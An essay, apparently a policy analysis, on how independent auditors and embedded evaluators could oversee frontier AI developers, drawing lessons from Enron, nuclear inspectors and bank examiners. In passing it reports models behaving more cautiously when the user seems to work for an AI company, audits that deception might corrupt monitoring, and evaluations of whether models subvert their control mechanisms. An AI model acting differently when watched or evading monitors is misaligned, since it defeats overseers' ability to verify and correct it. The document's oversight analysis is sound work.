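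An audit of an AI model is also harder to recheck than an audit of a factory's chimney emissions, because the model may respond differently to different auditors. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that Transluce gave frontier models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. The models tended to be more cautious when the user appeared to work for an AI company. The effects were small on average, but they alone might make a recheck differ from the original audit.

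Gujarat also had a regulator that could close a plant. Duflo and colleagues presume that plants cut their pollution because they expected the regulator to receive more reliable reports. Industry had earlier asked the state's High Court to abolish the audits, arguing that the regulator never followed them up. The court refused, but the complaint had some merit. More truthful audits of AI developers would inform the public but may not change the developers' behaviour much unless somebody can act on them.

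### Arthur Andersen and Enron

Financial auditors have had deep access to companies for much longer than anyone has had it to AI developers. American law requires listed companies to publish audited accounts. An auditor who cannot get the evidence it needs can qualify its opinion or refuse to give one, and either outcome can be disastrous for the company. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to draw a similar adverse conclusion when a developer withholds information without a good reason. The threat would be weaker as long as developers can do business without a clean audit.

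The weakness of financial auditing is that the company being audited pays the auditor. Enron, an American energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after using partnerships to keep debts off its accounts. Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms in the world, had approved those accounts. Enron had paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit. Andersen staff shredded Enron documents as the scandal grew, and a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later, but by then the firm had almost ceased to exist.

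Brundage and colleagues cite Enron as an example of what happens when auditors get most of their revenue from a few large clients. That description fits Andersen's Houston partners, whose careers depended heavily on keeping Enron as a client, much better than it fits the whole firm. Enron paid Andersen $52 million, less than 1% of the firm's worldwide revenue, so a limit on how much of a firm's revenue may come from one client would not have caught the problem.

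Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. It bars auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. A committee of independent directors, rather than the company's managers, must hire, pay and oversee the auditor. The partner in charge must hand over the account after five years. The act also set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a non-profit body that decides which firms may audit listed companies, and investigates and fines those firms. A levy, mostly on listed companies, pays for the board.

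The act did not change who pays for the audit itself, and a company could still keep the same audit firm for decades. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock market regulator, testified in favour of requiring companies to change auditors regularly, but the proposal failed. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

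It is hard to tell whether the Sarbanes-Oxley Act improved audits, because it took effect across the whole stock market and left no unaffected comparison group as clean as the one in Gujarat. Brundage and colleagues write that the profession has since continued to struggle with conflicts of interest and a focus on procedure that risks missing larger problems. They also mention the collapse of Wirecard, a German payments company, but the act did not govern its audits. They cite more direct evidence for one smaller measure: research in which audits improved when the lead auditor had to sign the findings.

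Credit ratings offer better evidence about payment. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies. The companies paid one agency and investors paid the other. Their ratings differed more where the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake. Another study they cite found that, within a single agency, the team that monitored existing ratings judged complex debt products more accurately than the more business-oriented team that issued the ratings. Both teams had the same employer, so a difference in access is unlikely to explain much of the gap in accuracy.

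Financial audits also disappoint people even when auditors are honest, because the public tends to believe that a clean audit rules out fraud, while auditors promise much less. AI audits could easily cause the same misunderstanding, since "audited" might mean three weeks of testing or three years of monitoring.

### The AI Assurance Levels

As a remedy, Brundage and colleagues propose labeling every audit with one of their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Unlike Charnock and colleagues' access levels, which cover only what an evaluator can see and use, AALs grade the audit's conclusions.

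| Level | Length | Main access | What the audit can still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, chain of thought, filters on or off, a few internal documents, interviews with key staff | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months | Adds grey-box access, samples of training logs, records of computing power, past incidents, interviews across teams | Problems outside the sample, long-running or sophisticated deception | $1 million or more |
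| AAL-3 | Several years | Adds white-box access to all models, training data, continuous monitoring, and authority to examine anything | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself or involves several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Adds tamper-evident logs, tests of the hardware, unannounced inspections, and several separate audit teams | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

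An AAL-1 auditor might conclude that it found no sign of a certain ability in three weeks of testing. An AAL-3 auditor could conclude that the company did no secret training runs above an agreed size. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January 2026, it estimated that AAL-2 would be feasible by the middle of the year. It gave early 2027 as a possible date for AAL-3 and late 2027 for AAL-4, if serious investment began soon.

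The independence rules become stricter at higher levels. An AAL-1 auditor has to make standard conflict-of-interest disclosures. At AAL-2 it also needs several sources of revenue and published terms of engagement, and staff who move between auditors and developers have to wait out a cooling-off period. AAL-3 is the first level at which the money must come from somewhere other than the developer.

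This order is convenient but questionable. An AAL-1 auditor takes most of the company's statements at face value, so readers depend heavily on the auditor's willingness to ask awkward questions. The audits in Gujarat involved only a day's visit and a set of measurements, yet the auditors' incentives made a very large difference. The case for the paper's order is that outside funding takes time to arrange, and requiring it for every audit now might mean having no audits. The paper does not defend payment by the developer as a long-term solution, and it calls for progress towards alternatives by the end of 2026.

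Lead auditors should not directly hold shares in the company they audit, and everyone else on the team should disclose any they hold. Audit firms should keep their audits strictly separate from consulting. The paper also calls for an accreditation programme and an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American accounting board, that could inspect audits and withdraw a firm's credentials.

An audit firm that worked only for frontier AI developers would struggle to meet the rule against depending too much on one client. Other professions typically consider a client too important once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. A firm with six developers as its only clients, all paying equal fees, would get about 17% from each. It would need at least seven such clients to stay under 15%, and ten to keep each at 10%. Brundage and colleagues recognise the difficulty and suggest that AI may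 need a higher threshold, or that audit firms could take on other kinds of work. However, the firms with the most other work are the large consultancies, and many of them sell AI.

### Anthropic and Accenture

Anthropic chose one of these consultancies, Accenture, in September 2026. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture will test Anthropic's models and their safeguards and assess whether the models pursue the goals Anthropic intends. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, and its evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such evaluations.

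Anthropic picked its own evaluator and agreed to pay it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic thinks pooled or government money would be better but will fund the work directly because neither source exists yet. Anthropic also acknowledged that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled system for funding them. It deserves some credit for pointing out the flaw in its own arrangement.

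The payment is probably not the main problem. An investment of $1 billion over five years is $200 million a year, and even if all of it went to Accenture, it would be well under 1% of Accenture's revenue. Accenture would therefore pass any ordinary test of financial dependence, as Arthur Andersen would have in 2000, when it was auditing Enron.

The more serious conflict is that Accenture makes money from Anthropic's products. In December 2025 the two companies formed a joint business group to help other companies adopt Anthropic's Claude models, and Anthropic (2025) announced that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on them. Stanciuc notes that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. If Accenture's evaluators found Claude unsafe, its consultants would have to explain this to the clients they had persuaded to use it.

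Accenture is therefore a customer and sales partner of the company it evaluates. It does not qualify as a "third party" even under the broad definition, which excludes only customers. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, published on the same day as Anthropic's announcement, requires evaluators to have no other significant business with the developer, and the arrangement appears to break that condition. A rule like the one in Sarbanes-Oxley would make Accenture choose between advising companies on how to use Claude and auditing Anthropic.

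There are arguments in Accenture's favour. It knows how businesses use AI, which a small research organisation may not. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) points out that Accenture announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days before the one with Anthropic. Accenture therefore has an interest in the success of Anthropic's rivals too, which makes it less dependent on Claude but gives it a stake in customers' confidence in AI generally. Its reputation would also suffer if it vouched for a model that then caused a disaster. But Andersen's whole business depended on its reputation, and its partners still approved Enron's accounts.

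### Pooled and public money

In a pool, each developer would pay into a common fund under a fixed formula, and a separate body would pay the auditors. This would break the direct link between a developer's payment and its auditor's income. A similar levy funds the American accounting board, but not the audits themselves.

Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle. If an AAL-3 audit cost $5 million a year, auditing six developers would cost $30 million, less than a sixth of what Anthropic alone expects to invest each year in its plan with Accenture. Brundage and colleagues stress that their estimates are very uncertain, and Anthropic's figure is for building capacity, not for a single audit. But even if audits cost several times as much as they estimate, the companies could easily afford a pool. Agreeing on who controls it would be harder.

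One weakness of a pool run by the developers is that none of the six gains from an auditor who alarms the public about AI in general, even though they compete with one another. Members could also leave a voluntary pool. If all six paid equally, one departure would cut the pool's income by a sixth, which is much better for an auditor than losing its only client. The auditors would still lose access to the company that left.

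Paying auditors from a common fund would not be enough if developers still chose them. If a common fund had paid Accenture but Anthropic had still picked it, Accenture would have had the same reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic. The Gujarat experiment changed selection and payment together, so it provides no evidence that pooled payment works alone.

Government funding would keep auditors from being controlled by the industry, but it would expose them to political pressure, and a new administration could cut their budget. It would also require a government willing to provide it. When the White House presented its agreement with AI companies in September 2026, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with them instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

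As a less ambitious step, any developer could now pay several years' fees in advance to an independent trustee, who would pass them on to the evaluator whatever it found. The developer would still have chosen the evaluator, but it could no longer punish a frank report by cutting off the money. In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks for funding that gives evaluators confidence they will still have money after an unflattering report. Anthropic's announcement gives a five-year figure for what the companies "expect to invest", which is not a guarantee.

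### The White House Accord

The agreement that the vice president was presenting will soon create a lot of work for auditors. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

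The accord originally had no deadlines, but the companies agreed to some when they met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim" to have an independent committee of its board meet by then to review its compliance.

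The commitments improve on having no outside auditor, and they cover companies that had shown less interest in embedded evaluators than Anthropic and OpenAI. But they leave much of the auditor's job undefined, including its purpose. The White House said companies will form a team and "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. This leaves unclear whether the auditor would monitor models continuously or carry out an audit that ends in a conclusion.

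Another problem is that each company writes its own standards and has to hire its auditor a month before those standards must be in place. An auditor hired in December might help to improve them, but it would then be judging its own advice, which Sarbanes-Oxley tries to prevent in finance. A company could also write modest standards and receive an accurate report that it had met them.

The December commitments set no minimum level of access, no rules on the auditor's independence and, as Stan notes, no deadline for finishing the audits. They also do not require anyone to publish the findings. A company could therefore keep its promise by signing a contract on 31 December with a firm that also sells the company's products and will report privately to the company's managers in the summer. Nothing suggests that any of the six plans to do this. But the public could not easily tell such a contract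 from a rigorous one, because both would count as hiring an external auditor.

Some of these gaps would be easy to close. The independent board committee could choose the auditor and receive its report directly, as audit committees do in finance. Each company could publish the contract, with commercially sensitive parts removed, and state which assurance level it had paid for. The developer would still pay the auditor and, through its board, choose it, but the managers being examined would no longer control the auditor, and readers would know what kind of audit they were getting.

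### Whether there are enough auditors

The six companies gave themselves four weeks from the December meeting to find auditors. Krywko wrote in September that no standard existed for what a rigorous AI audit involves, and that it was hard to find enough qualified people. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, because a role without one can't be audited.

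If Chiodo is right, the shortage is severe, because a frontier developer employs specialists in fields ranging from chip clusters to biological weapons. He may be asking for too much, since a financial auditor can check a bank by sampling records and testing the bank's own controls, without employing a counterpart for every trader. But that works partly because accountants have spent more than a century agreeing on which records to keep and what to look for.

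The number of people needed may be less of a problem than it seems. If an AAL-2 audit took ten people four months, six audits a year would take 240 person-months, or 20 people working full time. The world surely has 20 people who could do this, but it is much harder to find 20 who cover the necessary specialities between them, do not want a job at a developer, and work for firms without conflicts of interest.

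The largest professional firms could hire and train people quickly, but the accounting firms PwC and Deloitte, like Accenture, have a commercial interest in Claude. Anthropic's *PwC is deploying Claude to build technology* (2026) announced that PwC was expanding its use of Claude for itself and its clients. Deloitte also helps clients adopt Claude, according to Anthropic. Specialist non-profits are the obvious alternative, but they are small, and many have the ties that Bak-Coleman objects to.

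Individuals have similar conflicts, since many experts on frontier AI hold shares in the companies that build it. Most of these companies were still private when Brundage and colleagues wrote, so former employees could not easily sell their shares. Brundage and colleagues fear that excluding all shareholders would leave too few auditors. As a compromise, they propose letting recent employees work as subcontractors on narrow technical questions, while a lead auditor without shares takes responsibility for the whole report. Teams could also combine a large firm's auditing experience with a specialist group's knowledge of AI.

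This would allow audits to start sooner, but the lead auditor might understand little of the work and simply endorse what the subcontractors had written. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this danger and suggest requiring lead auditors to sign their findings, as in finance. Signing makes one person answerable for the report but does not give them the knowledge to challenge a specialist who used to work for the developer. For the most important findings, a second specialist with no ties to that developer could repeat the work. Because so few specialists are available, this is only practical if audits concentrate on a small number of claims, such as whether a model's safeguards work and whether the company has disclosed all its serious incidents.

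## Evaluators who work inside the company

Embedded evaluators are based in the developer's offices and work with its tools and among its employees, but they report to a different organisation. They can learn things that a visitor would not think to ask about, whereas an auditor who comes once a year mostly sees what the company has prepared. They also socialise with the people whose work they judge, which may make it harder to stay independent.

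Evaluators inside the company can learn, among other things, how a model came to behave as it does. Apollo Research wants outsiders to carry out routine "training-run assessments", which cover intermediate versions of a model, the tasks and rewards that shaped it, and the developer's response to any warning signs, little of which shows up in tests of the finished model.

Presence also helps evaluators catch temporary lapses. Suppose a company's staff stop following a safety procedure for two weeks at a random point in the year. An evaluator who spends six weeks there has about a 15% chance of overlapping with the lapse. Over four months the chance rises to about 37%, and a permanent resident is certain to be there. Good records narrow the gap, because a visitor in June can look up a lapse from March if someone recorded it.

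### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began stationing inspectors at power plants in the late 1970s and expanded the programme after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Most sites have had at least two resident inspectors, who work for the federal government. They walk through the control room, sit in on planning meetings and read the plant's daily fault reports. Specialists from regional offices visit for particular inspections.

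Federal rules require a nuclear plant's operator to give resident inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) a rent-free office and "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", subject to security and radiation checks. The operator's staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector is coming, and the operator may not punish workers who take safety concerns to the NRC. Resident inspectors cannot order a shutdown, but the NRC can, and it can also fine the operator. American law has required this employee-like access for decades, in an industry with dangerous material to protect.

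The NRC recovers most of its budget from fees on the companies it regulates, but an operator cannot withhold the fee because it dislikes an inspector. NRC inspectors may not own shares in nuclear companies. A resident inspector normally has to leave a plant after seven years, which is enough time to learn how the plant works and probably to become friends with people there.

Resident inspectors can still miss a great deal. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten about six inches into the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. Resident inspectors had worked at the plant while the lid was corroding. But nobody can examine the lid closely while the reactor is running, and the operator later admitted that its employees had misled the NRC about past inspections.

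The NRC's own Inspector General also concluded that the agency had let the plant postpone a shutdown largely to save the operator money. The NRC's chairman disputed this. If the Inspector General was right, the deference came from officials at headquarters, who didn't work at the plant or have friends there.

### Examiners in banks

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, have long kept teams of examiners year-round in the largest American banks. Examiners can demand a bank's records, and the Comptroller's examiners can question its officers under oath. Obstructing an examination is a federal crime. The Comptroller's office typically reassigns the examiner in charge of a large bank after about five years.

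In 2004, Congress passed a rule requiring senior bank examiners to wait a year before taking a job at a bank they have recently supervised. The rule followed a case at Riggs Bank in Washington, where the lead examiner from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency had gone to work for the bank. A Senate inquiry reported that he had earlier advised against formal action over the bank's weak money-laundering controls.

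The best-known evidence of capture comes from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which oversees many of the biggest banks. Although the New York Fed is a public body, the banks in its district hold its stock and elect six of its nine directors. In 2009 its president asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to examine why its supervisors had done so little before the financial crisis. One employee told Beim, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Beim found that supervisors deferred to the banks and feared contradicting their own bosses, and that the search for consensus weakened their findings.

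The New York Fed then hired specialists who were supposed to be more willing to speak up. One was Carmen Segarra, a lawyer whom it assigned to Goldman Sachs in late 2011. She concluded that the bank had no adequate firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest. The New York Fed dismissed her after seven months. She said her superiors had pressed her to change that conclusion and that she was dismissed for refusing, while the New York Fed said the reason was her performance. The courts dismissed her lawsuit on legal grounds without deciding whose account was true.

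Segarra had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, and in 2014 ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published excerpts. In one, the New York Fed's senior supervisor at Goldman describes a deal between Goldman and the Spanish bank Santander as "legal but shady". His team then raised the deal gently with Goldman. Afterwards one examiner suggested reassuring Goldman that the team's questions were not a criticism, so that it would keep disclosing such things.

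That remark complicates the idea that overseers will be frank once a company can no longer throw them out. Goldman could not expel the New York Fed, but it controlled what its staff volunteered, and an examiner who doesn't yet know what to ask for depends on that information. The examiners also faced pressure from their own superiors, so an evaluator's head office may encourage deference as well as protect against it.

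It is hard to say how much of this came from examiners sitting in the bank. Beim relied on interviews, and Segarra's recordings cover a few months in one team. Neither source compares embedded examiners with examiners who worked from the regulator's offices. A 2013 international review of the Comptroller's office nevertheless questioned whether its examiners should have their desks inside the banks.

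### The September pledges and the open letter

AI developers proposed their own version of embedding in September 2026, as details emerged of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's systems. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", in a passage that Gyges quotes in full. The team would verify that Anthropic followed its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess models during and after training. Amodei cited supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent. He committed Anthropic to the plan at once and wanted every frontier company to do the same.

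Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded on 12 September by pledging that OpenAI would do it too (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*).

A nuclear inspector can verify that an operator keeps its commitments because the plant's licence sets them out in great detail. AI developers have nothing comparable. Cotra argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly. Outsiders should instead pick a major question about risk, form hypotheses and look for evidence, much as scientists do. Embedding suits this work because the investigator can follow up a surprising result by checking more records. The outcome of such an investigation also depends more on the investigator's judgement, because there is no specific rule to check the company against.

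On 18 September the AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter on embedding, which set out five minimum conditions:

1. Evaluators are independent, control their own reports and disclose conflicts of interest. The company does not own or govern them, does no other significant business with them, and makes no payment that depends on what they find.
2. Each company admits several organisations with different expertise and viewpoints, and lets them say where they disagree with each other or with its staff.
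3. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak to the board without a filter. The company may remove only certain kinds of sensitive information, within a time limit.
4. The company does not retaliate against evaluators for reasonable methods or unflattering conclusions. Protection covers lawsuits and funding.
5. Evaluators get the same systems, data, tools and offices as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, and can talk candidly to staff one on one. Customers' sensitive data is an exception.

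More than 100 people signed in a personal capacity, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Some of the others, including Transluce's chief executive and a member of METR's policy staff, run or work for organisations that hoped to become embedded evaluators. These signatories had an interest in generous terms for evaluators, though people who want to read the evaluators' results share that interest.

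The fourth condition mentions lawsuits and money, which would not worry METR much, since it takes no fees. It omits the likelier punishment, which is that the company politely declines to invite its evaluators back.

### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic announced its terms for METR on 15 October. Six METR employees received company equipment, office space, and access to internal tools similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic also encouraged its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks (Сизов, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, 2026). That encouragement may matter as much as the equipment. Bank examiners have the legal right to ask for almost anything, but no law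 can make a trader volunteer that something looks wrong.

METR publishes its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic gave up any veto over publication but can remove information in certain categories.

Anthropic lets outsiders in because it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work. Some of the information would help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive. The company therefore wants evaluators to see the material and share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public. It is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

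### Four evaluators at OpenAI

A month later, on 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes them as pilots. The agreements differ considerably in scope.

Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert the mechanisms that keep them, or their successors, aligned and under control. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) divides this into four questions: whether training encourages subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. For the first stage, OpenAI is providing selected models, saved versions from different points in training, relevant data and records, and researchers who can explain them. Apollo plans to publish two reports.

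Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, to judge how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and attempts to game the training process. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists what its staff will see: a handful of models (including at least one for internal use only), their raw chains of thought, selected internal tests, and many transcripts from earlier runs. Both organisations intend to follow this with a fuller assessment in early 2027.

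METR's first task is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error, rewarding it for success. METR will look for failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed, and it sets its own priorities within the limits of that run and the agreed access. Mowshowitz quotes these terms from OpenAI's announcement, which also mentions a preliminary agreement for METR to assess OpenAI's monitoring.

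Goodfire's researchers, by contrast, will analyse the inner workings of OpenAI's models to help the company monitor and debug its training runs. They will publish some of what they learn as the work progresses, but their main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

### How the terms compare with the five conditions

METR and Transluce are fairly independent, since neither takes a fee from the company it is assessing and each writes its own report. But OpenAI reviews and approves every Transluce employee who takes part, and can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Those grounds are legitimate, though a company could also use them to keep out a researcher whose last paper embarrassed it. A nuclear operator has no such say over its inspectors. If OpenAI turns anyone down, Transluce could publish the number of refusals and the ground for each, which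 would make abuse much harder to hide.

OpenAI's protocols also include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which is better than relying on evaluators to police themselves. How much this helps will depend on how long the cooling-off period lasts. Based on practice in banking, a year seems a reasonable starting point.

Goodfire is harder to fit under the first condition, even setting aside Anthropic's investment in it. Mowshowitz thinks its role closely resembles contract work for OpenAI. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Such a refusal is decent evidence that a company values its autonomy, but a team that has helped debug a training run cannot credibly judge that run afterwards. It would be clearer to call Goodfire a specialist supplier that publishes some of its research, which is still a useful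 role. For Anthropic, the weak case is Accenture, which sells services based on Claude.

The second condition is that several evaluators cover a range of risks. OpenAI has four evaluators in its first phase, more than Anthropic had at work in October, but all four are studying closely related subjects, which are whether models misbehave and whether the safeguards would catch it. Anthropic's smaller group includes SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks. The overlap among OpenAI's evaluators does have one advantage, because if Apollo found subversion where Transluce thought OpenAI's tests were sound, readers would learn something about both assessments.

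Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has warned that evaluators' inconsistent methods make their results hard to compare, EconoTimes reports. METR is well placed to help, since it is the only organisation embedded at both companies and could ask both the same questions. It would need to persuade the two fierce rivals that it would not pass confidential information between them.

Both companies let evaluators explain the limits of their work, which is a large part of the third condition. Apollo calls this right "meta-transparency" and describes it as an essential part of its agreement. Transluce will say publicly what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how that affected its conclusions. This gives OpenAI a reason to hesitate before refusing access, and lets readers tell whether evaluators found nothing or were not allowed to look. But both companies keep rights to remove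 information, and some of OpenAI's restrictions go further than the letter would allow.

OpenAI's terms give Transluce good access to the board. Disputes go first to a contact at OpenAI and can then go to its executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If that isn't enough, Transluce can approach the committee directly. The committee will also receive Transluce's report with nothing removed. Segarra had nowhere comparable to go inside the New York Fed when her superiors disagreed with her.

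Short pilots can leave evaluators exposed to retaliation, the fourth condition, if they hope for more access later. Transluce's six weeks are a step towards "broader and deeper" access in 2027, on terms that the two sides have not settled. OpenAI will negotiate those terms at about the time it reads Transluce's first report. A fixed term should make an evaluator bolder when it has little left to lose, but Transluce has yet to get most of what it hopes for from OpenAI. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI may not ask for redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable, which protects the report but not the evaluator's chance of being invited back. OpenAI could easily fix this by agreeing on the 2027 terms before the pilot ends.

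The two companies differ most on the fifth condition, access. Anthropic's terms come close to the letter's wording. They give evaluators the same tools and offices as comparable staff and permit employees to talk to them. But the company still sets the limits of the work, as METR found when Anthropic dropped the planned check of its computing power. OpenAI's terms are much narrower, and Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

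### Whether OpenAI broke its promise

Several AI safety researchers doubt that OpenAI's new safety program goes far enough. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, points out in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the four evaluators have narrow scopes and that only two of them seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Apollo's evaluators may talk only to people OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. None of the four evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work.

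The rule about employees is the most worrying of these. Somebody who wants to report a problem that their manager is ignoring is unlikely to do so once the company has joined the conversation. Approved employees may be honest, but OpenAI chose them, and they know that OpenAI knows who they are. At a nuclear plant, by contrast, any worker can go to the resident inspector, and federal rules protect workers who do.

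Whether to give evaluators access to Slack is harder to decide. Years of informal messages contain early signs of trouble, but also jokes and personal matters, and staff who knew that outsiders were reading might take sensitive discussions elsewhere. A compromise would be to open only the channels where teams discuss training runs, safety tests and incidents, much as nuclear inspectors read a plant's fault reports but not its staff's private mail.

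OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list and can request formal statements from OpenAI about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

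The lack of standards is a weak excuse. OpenAI had the AI Evaluator Forum's letter two months before its announcement and Anthropic's terms one month before. Nobody had codified either, but Altman did not need a standard to know what "employee-like access" meant when he used the phrase.

Ahmad's reply is stronger. METR's assignment covers only OpenAI's largest run, but within it METR can sample saved versions of the model, read transcripts from training and testing, and study the records of misbehaviour. This may well be better than a desk and a Slack account for finding out what went wrong in that run. And because OpenAI picked its largest run, nobody can accuse it of offering up a harmless side project. But if METR finds nothing there, readers will learn little about the second largest run, or about how OpenAI's staff use models from day to day.

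Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots because OpenAI ran them voluntarily and chose credible partners, but he concludes that they do not meet Altman's commitment. He also notes that OpenAI presented them as keeping its promises under the White House Accord, without mentioning the stronger pledge from September. His reading seems right for now. The follow-up with Transluce, where broader access is supposed to appear first, should make it clearer whether OpenAI has abandoned the pledge or only postponed it.

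### Inspectors without an inspectorate

Gyges objects to embedding evaluators even on Anthropic's better terms. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, he answers with a flat no. The essay appeared in September, before Anthropic published the terms, but most of its argument does not depend on them.

Gyges's most important complaint is about authority. Bank examiners work for a government that can punish the bank and have its employees prosecuted, whereas METR works at Anthropic only as long as Anthropic allows it. Gyges calls the comparison with banking a malicious lie. The accusation of malice goes too far, since Amodei cited banking as a precedent for putting outsiders among the staff, which it is. But the comparison fails completely as a description of METR's power, because METR has no legal authority behind it.

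An advantage of this arrangement over bank examination is that METR publishes reports. Bank examiners' findings about a particular bank are mostly confidential, so the public could not see how gently the New York Fed was treating Goldman until Segarra released her recordings. METR's November report that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before reached lawmakers' allies and critics of the industry within days, and prompted calls for new regulation. METR relies on publicity in place of legal power, and publicity works better on companies that care about their reputation for safety.

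Gyges also thinks METR is far too small, but the comparison with banks favors METR more than he acknowledges. In 2012 the Comptroller's office had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan Chase for around 260,000 employees, or one for every 4,000. Six METR staff at a company with 6,000 employees would be one for every 1,000.

The same example shows how little such ratios guarantee. JPMorgan's traders in London lost more than $6 billion that year. A Senate inquiry found that the bank had left important data about the trades out of its regular reports, and that the examiners had failed to notice or object. Six people cannot monitor all of a frontier developer's work, but they might be able to examine two or three questions a year thoroughly, provided they get to choose them.

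METR also has social ties to Anthropic. It grew out of the Alignment Research Center, whose funding Gyges traces to Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Several prominent METR employees used to hold senior roles at Coefficient. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest and publish the result. This is a good idea because METR is currently responsible for applying its own conflict policy.

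These ties matter more when METR's staff are embedded in a company than they did when METR tested models from its own office. Capture among bank examiners seems to have grown out of ordinary working relationships. METR's staff arrive with some of those relationships already in place, unlike a resident inspector sent to an unfamiliar town.

Gyges says Anthropic should have signed an agreement that gave a real auditor enforceable powers, beyond the right to publish. An evaluator could have both. Anthropic could give METR a contract that guarantees access for, say, two years, lets an arbitrator decide whether a security breach justifies ending it early, and requires the company to explain any early exit in public. These terms would constrain Anthropic only if it wanted to remove METR.

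### Keeping embedded evaluators independent

Rotating evaluators is the standard remedy for capture, but AI evaluators are in short supply. METR's website lists 25 technical staff. If METR replaced its whole team of six at Anthropic every two years and never sent anyone back, it would run out of people in about eight years, or in about four if it did the same with a second team of six at OpenAI. That is workable, especially if METR grows, but the calculation assumes that all 25 are suited to the job and have no disqualifying ties.

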